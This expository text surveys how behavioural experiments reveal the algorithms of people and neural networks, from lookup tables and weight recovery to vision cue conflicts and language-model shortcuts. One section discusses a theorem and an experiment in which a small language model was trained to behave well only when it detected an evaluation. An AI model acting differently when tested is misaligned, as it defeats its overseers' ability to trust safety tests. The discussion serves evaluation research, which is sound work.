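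In a serial system, dimming the second signal adds as much time as dimming the first. This is not true of a parallel system at full speed, whether the task requires both signals or either one is enough. In the system with shared capacity, it is true when both signals are necessary but not when either is enough, so an experiment that always required both signals could not distinguish this system from a serial one.

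In 1995 Townsend and Nozawa published a method based on such comparisons, which uses the whole distribution of response times instead of the averages alone. They asked people to respond to dots of light that could appear in one or both of two places, and the results fitted parallel processing better than serial. The method can distinguish systems that plain response times cannot, but it requires the extra linking premise that dimming one signal does not directly alter the processing of the other.

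### A machine that looks up its answers

The philosopher Ned Block described the most extreme kind of mimic in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). His machine holds a typed conversation for up to an hour by looking up every reply. Its programmers have stored every sensible conversation that could take place in that time. When a person types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. Block thought the machine had no more intelligence than a toaster, even though its replies are as sensible as the programmers could make them.

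Ned Block imagined a machine that converses for an hour by looking up each reply in a table its programmers had stored. He was arguing against the view that intelligence is nothing more than a capacity for sensible responses, but the example also bears on how far behaviour can reveal an algorithm. No question asked within the hour would expose the table, and neither would timing, because the programmers could store a plausible delay with each reply.

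But nobody could build a table of every sensible conversation. Even if only two sensible words could follow at each point, a 300-word conversation would have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ versions, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. An investigator can therefore rule out the table by combining the behaviour with a fact about physics. Like Moore's limit on the number of states, this narrows the class of hypotheses but does not reduce it to one. For example, it cannot separate insertion sort from merge sort, because both fit on any computer.

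Experimenters can also use limits on size to detect tables small enough to build, by asking questions from a range too large for such a table to cover. A table needs only a hundred entries to answer a hundred fixed questions. To add any two whole numbers below a thousand, it needs a million, which a computer can easily store. For any two numbers below ten billion, it needs 10²⁰. If a system of modest size correctly adds ten-digit numbers that the experimenter has just picked at random, it must be doing something other than looking up the whole sum. It might still use a table for single digits and carry, as schoolchildren do.

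### When the outputs determine the weights

Mathematicians have proved nearly the opposite of Anderson's result for some families of neural network. Knowing the family and the complete input-output function is enough to determine the weights, apart from a few rearrangements that don't change the function.

A typical unit in such a network adds up its weighted inputs and passes the total through a fixed curve. One common curve, called ReLU, is max(0, *x*), which leaves positive totals alone and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose that a network with one unit multiplies its input by 2, applies this curve and multiplies the result by 3. Another multiplies by 1 and then by 6. They compute the same function, because

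3·max(0, 2*x*) = 6·max(0, *x*)

Both pairs of weights give 30 for an input of 5, and 0 for an input of −5. No experiment from outside could determine which pair a network has. Swapping two units, along with all their connections, also leaves the function unchanged. Such changes are called *symmetries* of the network.

In 1993 Francesca Albertini and Eduardo Sontag proved that for broad classes of networks with feedback, the function a network computes determines its number of units and its weights, except for the order of the units and possible reversals of sign. Charles Fefferman proved a similar result in 1994 for layered networks of any depth whose units use tanh, an S-shaped curve. In these networks, the function also determines the number of layers. Both proofs exclude certain special weights. For example, if the network multiplies a unit's output by zero, that unit has no effect on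 the function.

David Rolnick and Konrad Kording showed in 2020 how to recover weights in practice from networks that use ReLU. Take a network with two units that computes

max(0, *x* − 1) + 2·max(0, *x* − 3)

The network's graph is flat up to 1, rises with a slope of 1 until 3, and then rises with a slope of 3. An outsider can measure outputs to find the two bends and the change of slope at each, which are enough to reconstruct the formula. When the network has many inputs, the bends form surfaces instead of points. A surface from a unit in a later layer bends where it meets one from an earlier layer, which helps to show how the units are arranged.

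In work published in 2024, Flavio Martinelli and colleagues trained several networks, each larger than necessary, to imitate a target network, and then looked for units that recurred across the imitations. These units closely matched those of the target. The method recovered the weights of small trained networks with less than 10% extra units per layer.

Commercial language models are far too large for these methods, but in 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted the final layer of two older OpenAI models from their outputs, for less than $20 in fees. That layer turns a list of internal numbers into a score for every word fragment in the vocabulary. The scores for different inputs therefore vary in only as many independent ways as there are internal numbers, just as colour matches vary in only three. Carlini and colleagues counted 1,024 independent ways for one model and 2,048 for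 the other. As with the cones, the outputs determined the layer's weights only up to a reversible mixing.

The proofs assume that the outsider knows the curve and the exact output for every input. Real experimenters have only a finite number of measurements. If a network contains a combination lock, its complete function would reveal it, but a practical set of queries would probably miss it. The proofs also do not rule out Block's machine, because a lookup table is outside the family they cover.

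*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a recent survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), claims that two models with identical input-output behaviour may compute in radically different ways, one through robust features and the other through brittle shortcuts. The proofs do not contradict this claim. Some inputs break a brittle shortcut, so two such models behave identically only on the inputs that someone has tested, and the proofs do not apply to them.

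Recovering the weights is still not the same as finding the algorithm. Suppose a small network receives two positive numbers *a* and *b* and computes *b* + max(0, *a* − *b*), which is always the larger number. For 7 and 4 it adds 3 to 4, and for 4 and 7 it adds nothing to 7. A reader can see this from the formula because a single unit does the important computation. The formula for a network with billions of weights would be just as exact, but nobody could understand the network by reading it. An investigator also has to decide which description of the steps is useful. "Compare the numbers and keep the larger" and "add to the second number any amount by which the first exceeds it" both fit the small network, though the second description is closer to what its parts do.

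### What a finite set of tests can miss

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, applies the idea of identifiability to safety tests of language models. Developers usually put a model through a fixed set of tests and treat good behaviour as evidence that it is *aligned*, meaning that it would follow the intended norms in other situations too. In his framework, a hypothesis about alignment specifies how the model would behave in every possible interaction. His theorem rests on three assumptions:

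1. The evaluator sees behaviour in only a finite set of interactions.
2. The hypotheses include models that respond to cues associated with being tested.
3. Two of the hypotheses agree on every interaction in the test but differ elsewhere.

Therefore, no test of this kind can distinguish those two hypotheses. The probability of the whole record is the product of the probabilities of each message from the evaluator and each reply from the model. Since the two hypotheses give every reply the same probability throughout the test, they give every record the same probability.

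The theorem follows almost entirely from its third assumption, because a test cannot separate two hypotheses that agree on everything in it. The proof would also work without the second assumption, since any model with an untested combination lock would satisfy the third. In this respect the theorem closely resembles Moore's result that no finite experiment can rule out every other machine. Santos-Grueiro says that the theorem is not a universal impossibility result, and that constraints on behaviour outside the test could change the conclusion.

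In practice, it matters whether training produces models that respond differently to explicit and implicit signs of an evaluation. In one experiment, a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, was fine-tuned to comply when the prompt explicitly signalled an evaluation. It behaved differently when the prompt conveyed the same thing implicitly. This shows that someone can make such a model by ordinary training, but it does not show how often one arises by accident.

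His own toy example also shows how an experimenter can make progress. An agent has to reach a goal without touching lava. Blue guardrails line the bridge in all 1,000 test layouts, but only half the time in use. Three hypothetical agents all behave safely in the tests. The first always avoids lava. The second fails without the rails. The third follows the safe path when rails fill more than 90% of the places where they could be, and otherwise takes a risky shortcut to save steps.

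Adding layouts without rails would separate the first agent from the other two. To separate those two, an experimenter could try layouts with rails in 80% of the places, perhaps enough to guide the second agent but too few to keep the third off its shortcut. These diagnostic stimuli work because the experimenter has specific hypotheses about which cues the agents might be using. An agent using a cue that nobody had thought of would still pass.

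The second assumption matters more for predicting ordinary use. If evaluators test a model on inputs drawn at random from those it will meet in use, and nothing marks them as tests, then 3,000 tests without a failure indicate with 95% confidence that it fails less than about once in 1,000 times. This reasoning breaks down if the model can recognise the tests. Santos-Grueiro gives a limit on how much its behaviour can then change:

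*V* ≤ √(2*I*)

Here *V* is the largest difference in the probability of any behaviour between testing and use. *I* measures how much the model's observations reveal about whether it is being tested or used, when both are equally likely beforehand. The formula expresses *I* in natural units, in which one bit is about 0.69. A cue that always reveals which one it is carries one bit, and the formula then allows any difference. A cue that carries a hundredth of a bit limits the difference to about 12 percentage points. If the model has no information, each behaviour must be equally likely in testing and in use. Evaluators can therefore learn more from behaviour by making tests harder to recognise, although he doubts that behaviour alone can generally remove the ambiguity and turns to evidence from inside the model.

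### Seeing every part of a microprocessor

Access to the internals does not solve the problem by itself. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried standard neuroscience methods on the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip that ran early home computers and games and that engineers understand exactly. They simulated all 3,510 of its transistors, which gave them a complete wiring diagram and let them record every part at every moment. No neuroscientist can do this with a brain. They used the start of three games as examples of behaviour: *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

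They first removed each transistor in turn, as a neurologist might study the effects of brain damage. For nearly half the transistors, removal made no difference to any game, and for nearly half it stopped all three. For some of the rest, it stopped only one game. The chip has no parts devoted to a particular game, though a neuroscientist might have concluded from these results that some were *Donkey Kong* transistors. Its transistors carry out small general operations, such as adding binary digits, which one game used in its opening seconds and the others did not.

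Jonas and Kording also looked for transistors whose activity varied with the brightness of the screen, and for patterns in the combined activity of many transistors. They found plenty of structure, including signals related to the chip's clock. But they did not find the organisation an engineer would describe, in which some parts store numbers, others do arithmetic and others fetch the next instruction.

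The games were a poor choice of behaviour for finding that organisation, since starting one involves thousands of different operations. Someone who suspected that the chip added binary numbers could have used much simpler inputs. In binary, 2 + 1 is 10 + 01, which needs no carrying, while 3 + 1 is 11 + 01, which does. If removing a transistor spoiled the second sum but not the first, that transistor would probably be involved in carrying. The same kind of experiment would then bear on a hypothesis about what the chip computes.

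John Krakauer and colleagues made a similar argument about brains in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (2017). New techniques let researchers switch chosen neurons on and off to show that they are necessary for a behaviour, or sufficient to cause it. Krakauer and colleagues argued that this identifies the parts involved without explaining what they do, and that careful analysis of the behaviour should usually come first.

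One of their examples concerns the slow movements of people with Parkinson's disease. In a 2007 experiment, Pietro Mazzoni, Anna Hristova and Krakauer tested the obvious explanation, that patients slow down because they can no longer move both quickly and accurately. They asked patients to reach for targets within set ranges of speed. The patients were as accurate as healthy people at the same speeds, but needed more attempts to make enough movements at the required speed. The researchers concluded that the patients could move at normal speed but were less inclined to make the effort. A neuroscientist who accepts this will look in the brain for signals about the effort a movement takes, which someone who had only recorded neurons during slow movements might not have thought to look for.

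## Designed images and displays for artificial vision systems

Artificial vision systems are in some respects easier to experiment on than people. An experimenter can show a network any number of images. With the network's weights, the experimenter can also calculate how changing each pixel would alter the response, and use this to construct a diagnostic stimulus.

### Shape against colour, then against texture

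In a *cue conflict*, two sources of information that usually agree point to different answers. *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (Ritter, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) used a conflict between shape and colour in the experiment described earlier. In one trial, the new object was a silver tuning fork, and the alternatives were a black tuning fork and a silver guitar capo.

One of the networks, Inception, had learned to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large collection sorted into 1,000 categories. For each photograph, the researchers took the list of numbers that the network computes just before it chooses a category. They compared the new object's list with those of two alternatives, one with the same shape and one with the same colour, and gave the new object the label of the alternative with the more similar list. The object with the same shape had the more similar list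 in 68% of 50 trials with photographs from the research on children, and in 97% of 30 trials with photographs from the web. The researchers concluded that the network had a stronger bias towards shape than colour. In a summary for general readers, Barrett and Ritter wrote that the networks also favoured shape over texture, but their photographs set shape against colour.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) directly tested the role of texture in *convolutional neural networks* (CNNs), which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. CNNs did much worse than people on silhouettes and outline drawings, which contain little or no texture. But the networks had been trained on photographs, so they might have failed only because these images were unfamiliar. The researchers therefore made more natural-looking images in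 which shape and texture disagreed, such as a cat with an elephant's skin.

The images were made by *style transfer*, which adjusts an image's pixels until a network's responses to it meet two conditions. The responses at each place must resemble those to a photograph of an object, which preserves the object's layout. The correlations between responses, averaged over the whole image, must resemble those for a texture, which preserves the texture's surface pattern but not the positions of its parts.

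The researchers made 1,280 images in 16 categories from 160 photographs of objects and 48 textures, using only photographs and textures that all four of their networks classified correctly. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and then clicked on one of 16 icons. When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape 95.9% of the time. The figure was 22.1% for ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, and between 17 and 43% for the other three networks.

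Geirhos and colleagues concluded that CNNs trained on ImageNet recognise objects mainly by texture, but showed that the network's design does not make this inevitable. They retrained ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet in which style transfer had replaced each photograph's texture with that of a randomly chosen painting. Texture no longer helped to identify the object, and the network's shape choices rose from 22% to 81%.

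### Does the winning cue matter most?

A cue-conflict test can show a complete preference for a cue that the system doesn't need. Suppose a network adds up the evidence for each category and picks the highest total. A cat's shape gives 3 units of evidence for "cat" and its fur texture gives 5, while elephant skin gives 5 for "elephant". The network will call a cat with elephant skin an elephant every time. But if an experimenter removes the texture, the network will still recognise every cat, because the shape gives evidence for "cat" and nothing competes with it.

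Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, therefore removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy fell. They also objected that style transfer had spread the texture in the earlier images over the background as well as the object, which gave texture an advantage. They added that the textures contained pieces of outline, and that the icons people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to answer by shape.

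Twenty people and twelve networks classified 800 photographs. The researchers cut each photograph into squares and shuffled them, using 9 squares to disrupt overall shape and 36 to disrupt local shape. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the photographs to grey. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original photographs.

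| | 9 shuffled squares | 36 shuffled squares | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP, trained on images with captions | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues concluded that CNNs rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture. However, the smoothing they used to suppress texture was weaker than the shuffling they used to suppress shape. By their own measurements, a nearly identical smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while shuffling 36 squares left only about 18% of the shape. A network that depended equally on both cues would probably lose more accuracy from the shuffling. Shuffling also adds false edges where the squares meet.

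The two groups also define texture differently. For Geirhos and colleagues, a texture is any pattern with the same statistics everywhere, so a crowd of small bottles counts as a texture even though each bottle has a shape. Burgert and colleagues count the outlines of small parts as local shape. A network that recognised objects from small, distinctive patterns, largely regardless of how they fit together, could produce both sets of results. The newer results do show that this tendency depends heavily on training. It also depends on the subject matter. Networks trained on satellite and aerial images lost much more accuracy when the researchers smoothed the texture, and most networks trained on medical images lost a lot without colour.

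Kim, Lee and colleagues found in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) that people often could not identify the textures in the 2018 images. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement, people's answers scored 0.73 for the shapes and 0.29 for the textures. Networks choosing from all 1,000 of their categories identified the shape in 4% of the images and the texture in 21%. The usual score is a ratio, so it does not reflect such failures. A network that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that identifies 80% and 20%.

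Kim and colleagues made 6,000 new images, each showing mainly shape or mainly texture. The images covered ten categories with distinctive shapes, such as hourglasses, and ten with distinctive textures, such as brain coral. A network scored 1 for an image if it ranked the correct category first among all the categories, a half if it ranked it second, a third if it ranked it third, and so on. They averaged these scores separately for shapes and textures. On this test, texture accounted for 0.49 of ResNet-50's combined score, compared with 0.77 on the old images.

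The new images are clearer, but 0.49 is not a corrected version of 0.77, because showing a network one cue at a time measures how well it can use each cue, not which one prevails when they disagree. The shapes and textures also come from different categories, so the balance depends partly on which categories the researchers chose. The main argument for the new test was that it showed certain kinds of training increasing the preference for shape, as the researchers expected. This is weak support, because the test is meant to find out whether such expectations are right.

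"This network uses texture" could mean that the network follows texture when it conflicts with another cue, that it fails without texture, or that texture alone is enough. ResNet-50 with basic training fits the first description on the 2018 images, but the evidence that it fails without texture is much weaker.

### Images that a network cannot tell apart

Colour matches reveal which differences between lights the eye discards. Researchers can learn the same about any stage of an artificial network by calculating its metamers, which are different images that produce the same output at that stage. Suppose a stage receives three pixels, *p*, *q* and *r*, and passes on two numbers, *p* + *q* and max(0, *r* − *p*). It passes on 6 and 0 for both (2, 4, 1) and (5, 1, 3). If later stages receive nothing else, they cannot distinguish the two images.

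In 2023, Jenelle Feather and colleagues generated metamers for networks that recognise objects and for networks that recognise spoken words. For images, the procedure was:

1. Show the network a photograph and record how every unit at the chosen stage responds.
2. Show it random noise and measure how far the responses at that stage differ from the recorded ones.
3. Calculate how each pixel affects the difference, and change all the pixels slightly to reduce it.
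4. Repeat the second and third steps until the responses match closely, then check that the network gives the result the same category as the photograph.

The researchers then asked people to classify the metamers. People could usually recognise those made from early stages, which keep most of the detail. They could not recognise many of those made from late stages at all, even though the network put them in the same category as the original photographs.

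The differences that a system ignores are called its *invariances*. If a late stage of the network had the same invariances as human object recognition, people would recognise its metamers. Since they don't, the stage must discard some differences that matter to people. The strangeness of the images doesn't explain the failure, because an image that produced the same internal state in people as the photograph would be recognisable to them, however unusual its pixels were. This follows from Brindley's premise that equal signals lead to equal perceptions.

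Metamers that people can recognise don't show that a network stage ignores the same differences as people. A stage that kept every pixel would have perfectly recognisable metamers, but it would ignore nothing, whereas people ignore a great deal. Researchers can use *adversarial examples*, images with changes that people hardly notice but that alter a network's answer, to find differences that people ignore and networks do not. Feather and colleagues found that training networks to resist such changes made their metamers easier for people to recognise, though people still recognised them less often than the networks did.

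They also found that the metamers people failed to recognise tended to be unrecognisable to other networks too. This suggests that many of these invariances are specific to one network and are not required by the task. It is less clear how much the invariances matter for ordinary photographs, because the procedure starts from noise and finds only one of many possible metamers, which the network might never encounter in use.

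### Images on which two networks disagree

Good networks classify ordinary handwritten digits nearly the same way people do, so these digits cannot show which network works most like a person. In 2020, Tal Golan, Prashant Raju and Nikolaus Kriegeskorte generated *controversial stimuli*, images that two networks confidently assign to different classes.

To make one, they chose two networks and two answers, such as 3 for network A and 7 for network B. They started from noise and adjusted the pixels to raise the smallest of four numbers:

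- A's probability that the image contains a 3
- 1 minus A's probability that it contains a 7
- B's probability that it contains a 7
- 1 minus B's probability that it contains a 3

If the numbers are currently 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.95, the next change should make B more confident that it sees a 7. When all four are close to 1, the networks clearly disagree. People then judge how likely each digit is to be present. If they see a 3, the image counts against B; if they see a 7, it counts against A; and if they see neither, it counts against both.

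Golan and colleagues did this for handwritten digits and for small photographs of objects. In both cases, the networks that best predicted people's judgements had learned something about which images are likely to occur, as well as how to label them. Networks that had learned only to assign labels did worse, and no network fully explained the judgements.

This is the method of diagnostic stimuli, but it automates the search for them. The winning network is only the best of those the experimenters included, and the networks differed in several ways at once. The ranking is therefore some evidence that people's visual systems also represent which images are likely, but it does not show that this is why the winning network ranked first.

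In a 2025 paper, Feather, David Lipshutz and colleagues adapted the idea to compare many networks at once. They calculated two small distortions of a photograph, chosen so that the networks would differ as much as possible in which distortion they registered as the larger change. They used the method to show how training and architecture affect what networks are sensitive to. The same pairs could be shown to people, who would only have to say which distortion was easier to see.

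### Objects that appear only when dots move

To test whether a network sees structure from motion, researchers can use moving-dot displays like those they show to people. Single images cannot test this because they contain no motion. A network trained on ordinary video might fail on a moving-dot display either because it lacks the necessary process or because it has never received input that looks like dots.

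An experimenter can separate these explanations by using the same dots for an easier task, such as reporting whether they all move left or right. A network that also fails this task probably can't process the display format. If it succeeds but still can't find the object, a missing process becomes more likely. Training the network on other dot displays first, or comparing two networks that differ only in whether they have the process, would also help.

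In 2024, Matthias Tangemann, Matthias Kümmerer and Matthias Bethge tested 40 networks that estimate *optical flow*, the movement of each point in a video. Their estimates were poor on random dots, and a system that used them to separate an object from its background did worse than people. When the researchers replaced the optical-flow network with a motion-energy model based on brain recordings, the system matched people at identifying the object's shape. Neither version of the system was trained on dots.

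The networks failed at the first stage, measuring motion. These failures do not show that the networks were unable to group things that move together, because the grouping stage never received usable measurements. The motion-energy model succeeded, which shows that a system can handle dots without having seen them before if it measures motion suitably.

*GenMatter* (Li, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that groups moving points into small patches of matter, and the patches into larger clusters, by searching for the grouping that best explains the motion. Each cluster has its own rigid movement. Its patches can depart from that movement, but the model penalises them for doing so, which gives it a built-in preference for rigidity like the one some researchers think people have.

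The researchers made 27 displays in which some dots moved with an object or the background and others flickered at random. They asked 150 people whether a red dot and a green dot belonged to the same object. The model's accuracy on each display accounted for 86% of the variation in people's accuracy. The accuracy of FlowSAM, a recent network that separates objects using optical flow, accounted for 4%.

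The model also made some of the same mistakes as people. In one display, an object slid slowly across the background, and 84% of people wrongly judged that the two dots belonged to the same object. The model made the same mistake in 88% of its runs. Shared mistakes are better evidence of a similar process than shared correct answers, which any accurate method would produce.

FlowSAM may also have failed because its input was unfamiliar. Comparing GenMatter with two simplified versions that had no clusters is more informative. These versions accounted for only 35% and 41% of the variation, and unfamiliar dots cannot explain their lower scores because they were tested on the same displays. The experiment therefore supports the idea that grouping patches into larger moving objects matters in this task, although the simplified versions also differed from the full model in other details.

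The researchers also made 140 short videos of solid objects rotating in front of backgrounds with matching textures, so the objects were hard to detect in any single frame.

| System | Pixels classified correctly | Overlap with the true object |
|---|---|---|
| SegAnyMo | 33% | 0.26 |
| FlowSAM | 87% | 0.67 |
| GenMatter | 94% | 0.72 |

The scores measure only how well each system marked the region the object covered. This does not require knowing the object's shape in depth, though Li and colleagues describe it as recovering three-dimensional structure from motion. GenMatter still classified 89% of the pixels correctly when the researchers withheld all estimates of depth. They also did not test people on these videos. To test for shape, they could have asked the model and people to compare the depths of two points on the object, or to tell a sphere from an egg pointing at the viewer.

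People cope well with an unfamiliar format even when the motion comes from real life. Kumar and Giese (2026), in *Appearance-free Action Recognition*, showed 22 people labelled videos of five actions, such as lunges and pull-ups, and then tested them on versions that kept only the motion. People scored 99% on new ordinary videos, 84% when dense noise carried the motion, and 79% when scattered dots that lasted only eight frames carried it. Guessing would give 20%. The researchers had removed very easy and very difficult clips, so the exact percentages matter less than the finding that people handled the new format without practice.

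Kumar and Giese also built a network with separate pathways for appearance and motion and trained it only on ordinary videos. It did better on the altered videos than the other networks they tested, but worse than people. Removing the motion pathway reduced its performance on the altered videos the most. As with the motion-energy model, a suitable way of handling motion made up for some of the missing experience.

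### Motion in a still picture

In the Rotating Snakes illusion, a still picture of rings seems to turn, especially just after the viewer's eyes move. Each ring repeats a sequence of light and dark elements, and changing their order removes the effect. Rosario, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Do vision models perceive illusory motion in static images like humans?*, tested ten models of motion perception on this picture. They showed each model the picture held still, appearing suddenly, or shifting by 15 to 120 pixels to imitate eye movements.

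Each model estimated the motion at every point, and the researchers compared its estimates with a rotation like the one people report. A score of 1 means the same pattern of rotation, 0 means no resemblance, and −1 means rotation in the opposite direction. Most models scored close to 0. Only one, Dual, showed partly human-like rotation, mainly after small shifts, and the rotation was patchy even in its best results. Dual showed this rotation for grey and blue-yellow pictures but often gave the opposite rotation for red-green ones.

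In one control, the researchers reordered the elements so that the illusion disappeared, and Dual's score fell to about 0. In another, they actually rotated the reordered pictures, and nine of the ten models detected the rotation. Those nine could therefore process pictures of this kind and represent rotation, so an unfamiliar format is unlikely to explain why eight of them missed the illusion.

Dual has one pathway that responds to moving changes in brightness and another that can respond to more complex patterns. Removing either pathway and retraining the model greatly reduced its resemblance to people, although it still detected real rotation. Two other models still did not show the illusion after training on the same videos as Dual. These results suggest that the other models lack a process that contributes to the effect. Training also matters, because Dual lost most of the effect when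 the researchers left out two kinds of training video, including those of shiny or transparent objects.

The scoring method may have made some failures look more complete than they were. When the picture shifts, a model's output should include the shift, but the target contains only rotation. Suppose a model correctly outputs a shift of 30 pixels everywhere, plus an illusory rotation with a typical size of 3 pixels. Its score will be 3/√(30² + 3²), or about 0.1, even if the rotation has exactly the right pattern. Subtracting the average movement before scoring would remove this problem.

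Rosario and colleagues also did not test any new people. They based the target rotation on earlier findings and compared the models with published judgements of similar pictures in varying shades of grey. People see the illusion mostly in their peripheral vision, which none of the models simulates. Some models may therefore fail because of how they sample the image rather than how they compute motion.

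### Rigid-looking video

Video generators now produce realistic clips of rooms and objects as if filmed by a moving camera. The furniture usually looks rigid, which might suggest that the generator represents rigid objects. In *NRG-Twins*, Fan, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how rigid the contents of these clips are.

A generated scene has no real counterpart to measure it against, so the researchers started with real videos of homes. They gave a generator a few frames from each video and had it create the frames in between. They estimated the camera's path in the generated video and calculated where each point would appear in each frame if the scene were rigid. The angle at the camera between that position and the point's actual position measures how far the video departs from rigidity. The comparison is fair because two perspective views with enough matching points normally determine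 a rigid scene. A rigid video that passes through the real frames should therefore show the real room, except for anything hidden in those frames.

In 871 such videos, about two thirds of the measured pixels were within 0.075° of the correct position. Around 1.5% were off by 0.6° or more, which is more than measurement error alone can explain. On real frames, point-tracking errors produced violations that large in only about 0.05% of pixels.

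In a small test of whether viewers notice such errors, seven people saw two copies of a real video, one of which had a region deformed by a known amount between 0.15 and 2.4°, and tried to identify the altered copy. For each amount, the group was right in only 2 to 16 of 42 judgements, even though the largest deformation was four times the size that the researchers treated as a clear violation. Participants could also answer "both" or "can't tell", so these scores should not be compared with a chance rate of 50%. The test used artificial deformations of real video, and the errors that generators actually make may be easier or harder to see.

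The researchers trained a program that could find violations from the generated video alone. Given one clearly displaced pixel and one correctly placed pixel, it would rate the displaced one as more suspicious 85% of the time. So the video contains the information, even if people make little use of it. People likewise saw Norman and Todd's wire figures as rigid when the figures were stretched along the line of sight.

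A video that looks rigid may not be rigid, and even perfectly rigid output would not show how the generator produced it. One generator might construct a stable three-dimensional layout and calculate each view from it. Another might keep each part of the image consistent with its neighbours and with nearby frames, without representing any object as a whole. Both could produce convincing furniture in a short clip. Small violations of rigidity would not rule out a stable layout, because a generator that has one could draw each view slightly inaccurately.

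A more diagnostic test would turn the camera away from an irregular object and then return to it from a new angle. A generator that maintains a stable layout should show the same object, with the parts already shown in the correct relation to each other. If the generator only keeps nearby frames consistent, the object should tend to change while out of view. The new angle matters because a generator with access to earlier frames could pass the test from the old angle by copying them.

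## Designed tests for language models, checked against their internals

Developers train a language model to predict the next fragment of a text, and this training also enables it to answer questions, decode messages and add numbers. Researchers can check what they infer from a model's answers against its internal activity. One method is a *probe*, a small classifier trained to read a quantity, such as a digit, from that activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present, although the model may not use it. An *intervention*, which alters some of the activity to see how the answer changes, gives stronger evidence that the model uses the information.

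### Word overlap or grammar

In 2019, Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen tested models that classify whether one sentence implies another. One of them, Google's language model BERT, scored 84% on the standard test. The researchers suspected that such models predicted an implication whenever the second sentence used only words from the first. In the training data, this shortcut gave the right answer for 2,158 pairs of sentences and the wrong answer for only 261.

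They therefore generated thousands of pairs for which the shortcut fails. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor", even though the first sentence contains every word of the second. The models were nearly always right when the correct answer was yes, but BERT was right at most about a fifth of the time when it was no. A model that merely found passive sentences confusing should have been right about half the time, so the low scores suggest that BERT used the shortcut.

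BERT might have lacked the grammatical information, or had it without using it. If it lacked the information, a few extra training examples should help very little. In 2020 Junghyun Min and colleagues added a small number of examples with the subject and object swapped, and BERT's accuracy on pairs that depend on word order rose from 28% to 73%. Its score on the standard test did not change. BERT had probably learned the relevant grammar already, but its original training for this task had rarely required it.

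McCoy, Min and Linzen also trained 100 copies of BERT that differed only in their random seeds. All scored between 83.6 and 84.8% on the standard test, but on pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", their scores ranged from 0 to 66%. Jeevesh Juneja and colleagues later compared the weights of copies like these. Averaging the weights of two copies that both relied on word overlap gave a working model, and so did averaging two that both used grammar. Averaging one of each gave a worse model. The division seen in the behavioural test was therefore also present in the weights, although comparing the weights did not show what steps either kind of network takes.

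Chantal Shaib, Vinith Suriyakumar and colleagues tested for a subtler shortcut in 2025. If many geography questions in the training data share a grammatical pattern, a model might use the pattern to decide what kind of answer to give. They kept the pattern of "Where is Paris located?" but replaced every word except "Paris", giving "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", and a model could still answer "France". This example alone is weak evidence, because the word "Paris" might be enough to suggest France.

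The opposite change, keeping a question's meaning but using a pattern from another subject, is more informative. Models often failed to give an answer they had given before, though a model that used only the words and their meaning should still have given it. The researchers found this effect both in models they had trained on artificial data, where they controlled which patterns went with which subjects, and in commercial models such as GPT-4o. They identified a cue that the models use, but a model could use it through many different internal steps.

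### Predicting which sums will go wrong

People usually add from right to left so that they can carry, whereas a language model writes its answer from left to right. In 147 + 255 = 402, the units add up to 12, giving a carry to the tens. The tens then add up to 10 instead of 9, giving a carry to the hundreds. A model that writes the 4 first must already have accounted for the units.

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, proposed that models look only one digit ahead. They first probed Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B while the models were writing the first digit of a three-digit answer. The probes identified the second digit much more accurately than the third, which they never got right more than 24% of the time. They then worked out which errors a one-digit look-ahead would cause.

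In 147 + 293, the tens digits add up to 13, so they produce a carry whatever the units are. A model that looks one digit ahead can therefore correctly write 4 as the hundreds digit. In 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9, so whether they produce a carry depends on the units, which the model has not looked at. The researchers assumed that it would then choose between 3 and 4 at random. They tested the prediction on five kinds of sum, with 100 examples of each.

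| Kind of sum | Example | Predicted score for first digit | Mistral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 231 + 124 = 355 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Carry from the units stops at the tens | 236 + 125 = 361 | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Tens add up to 10 or more | 252 + 163 = 415 | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Tens add up to 9, with a carry from the units | 246 + 155 = 401 | 50% | 77% | 81% |
| Tens add up to 9, with no carry | 256 + 142 = 398 | 50% | 71% | 86% |

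The models had trouble with exactly the two kinds of sum that the hypothesis predicted, but they did too well on them for its strict version to be true. A model that ignored the units could not distinguish the two kinds, so it should predict a carry equally often for both. Any bias that raised its score on one would lower its score on the other, so the two scores should add up to about 100%. They add up to 148% for Mistral and 167% for Gemma. The models must therefore use some information about the units when predicting the first digit, though not enough to predict it reliably.

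The overall scores are less informative. Baeumel and colleagues predicted that the first digit would be right 97.4% of the time, close to the 94.6 to 98.0% they observed. They assumed that all 19 possible totals of two digits are equally common, but a total of 9 is the most common, occurring for 10 of the 100 pairs. With random digits, their hypothesis therefore predicts 95%, which is lower than three of the four scores they reported.

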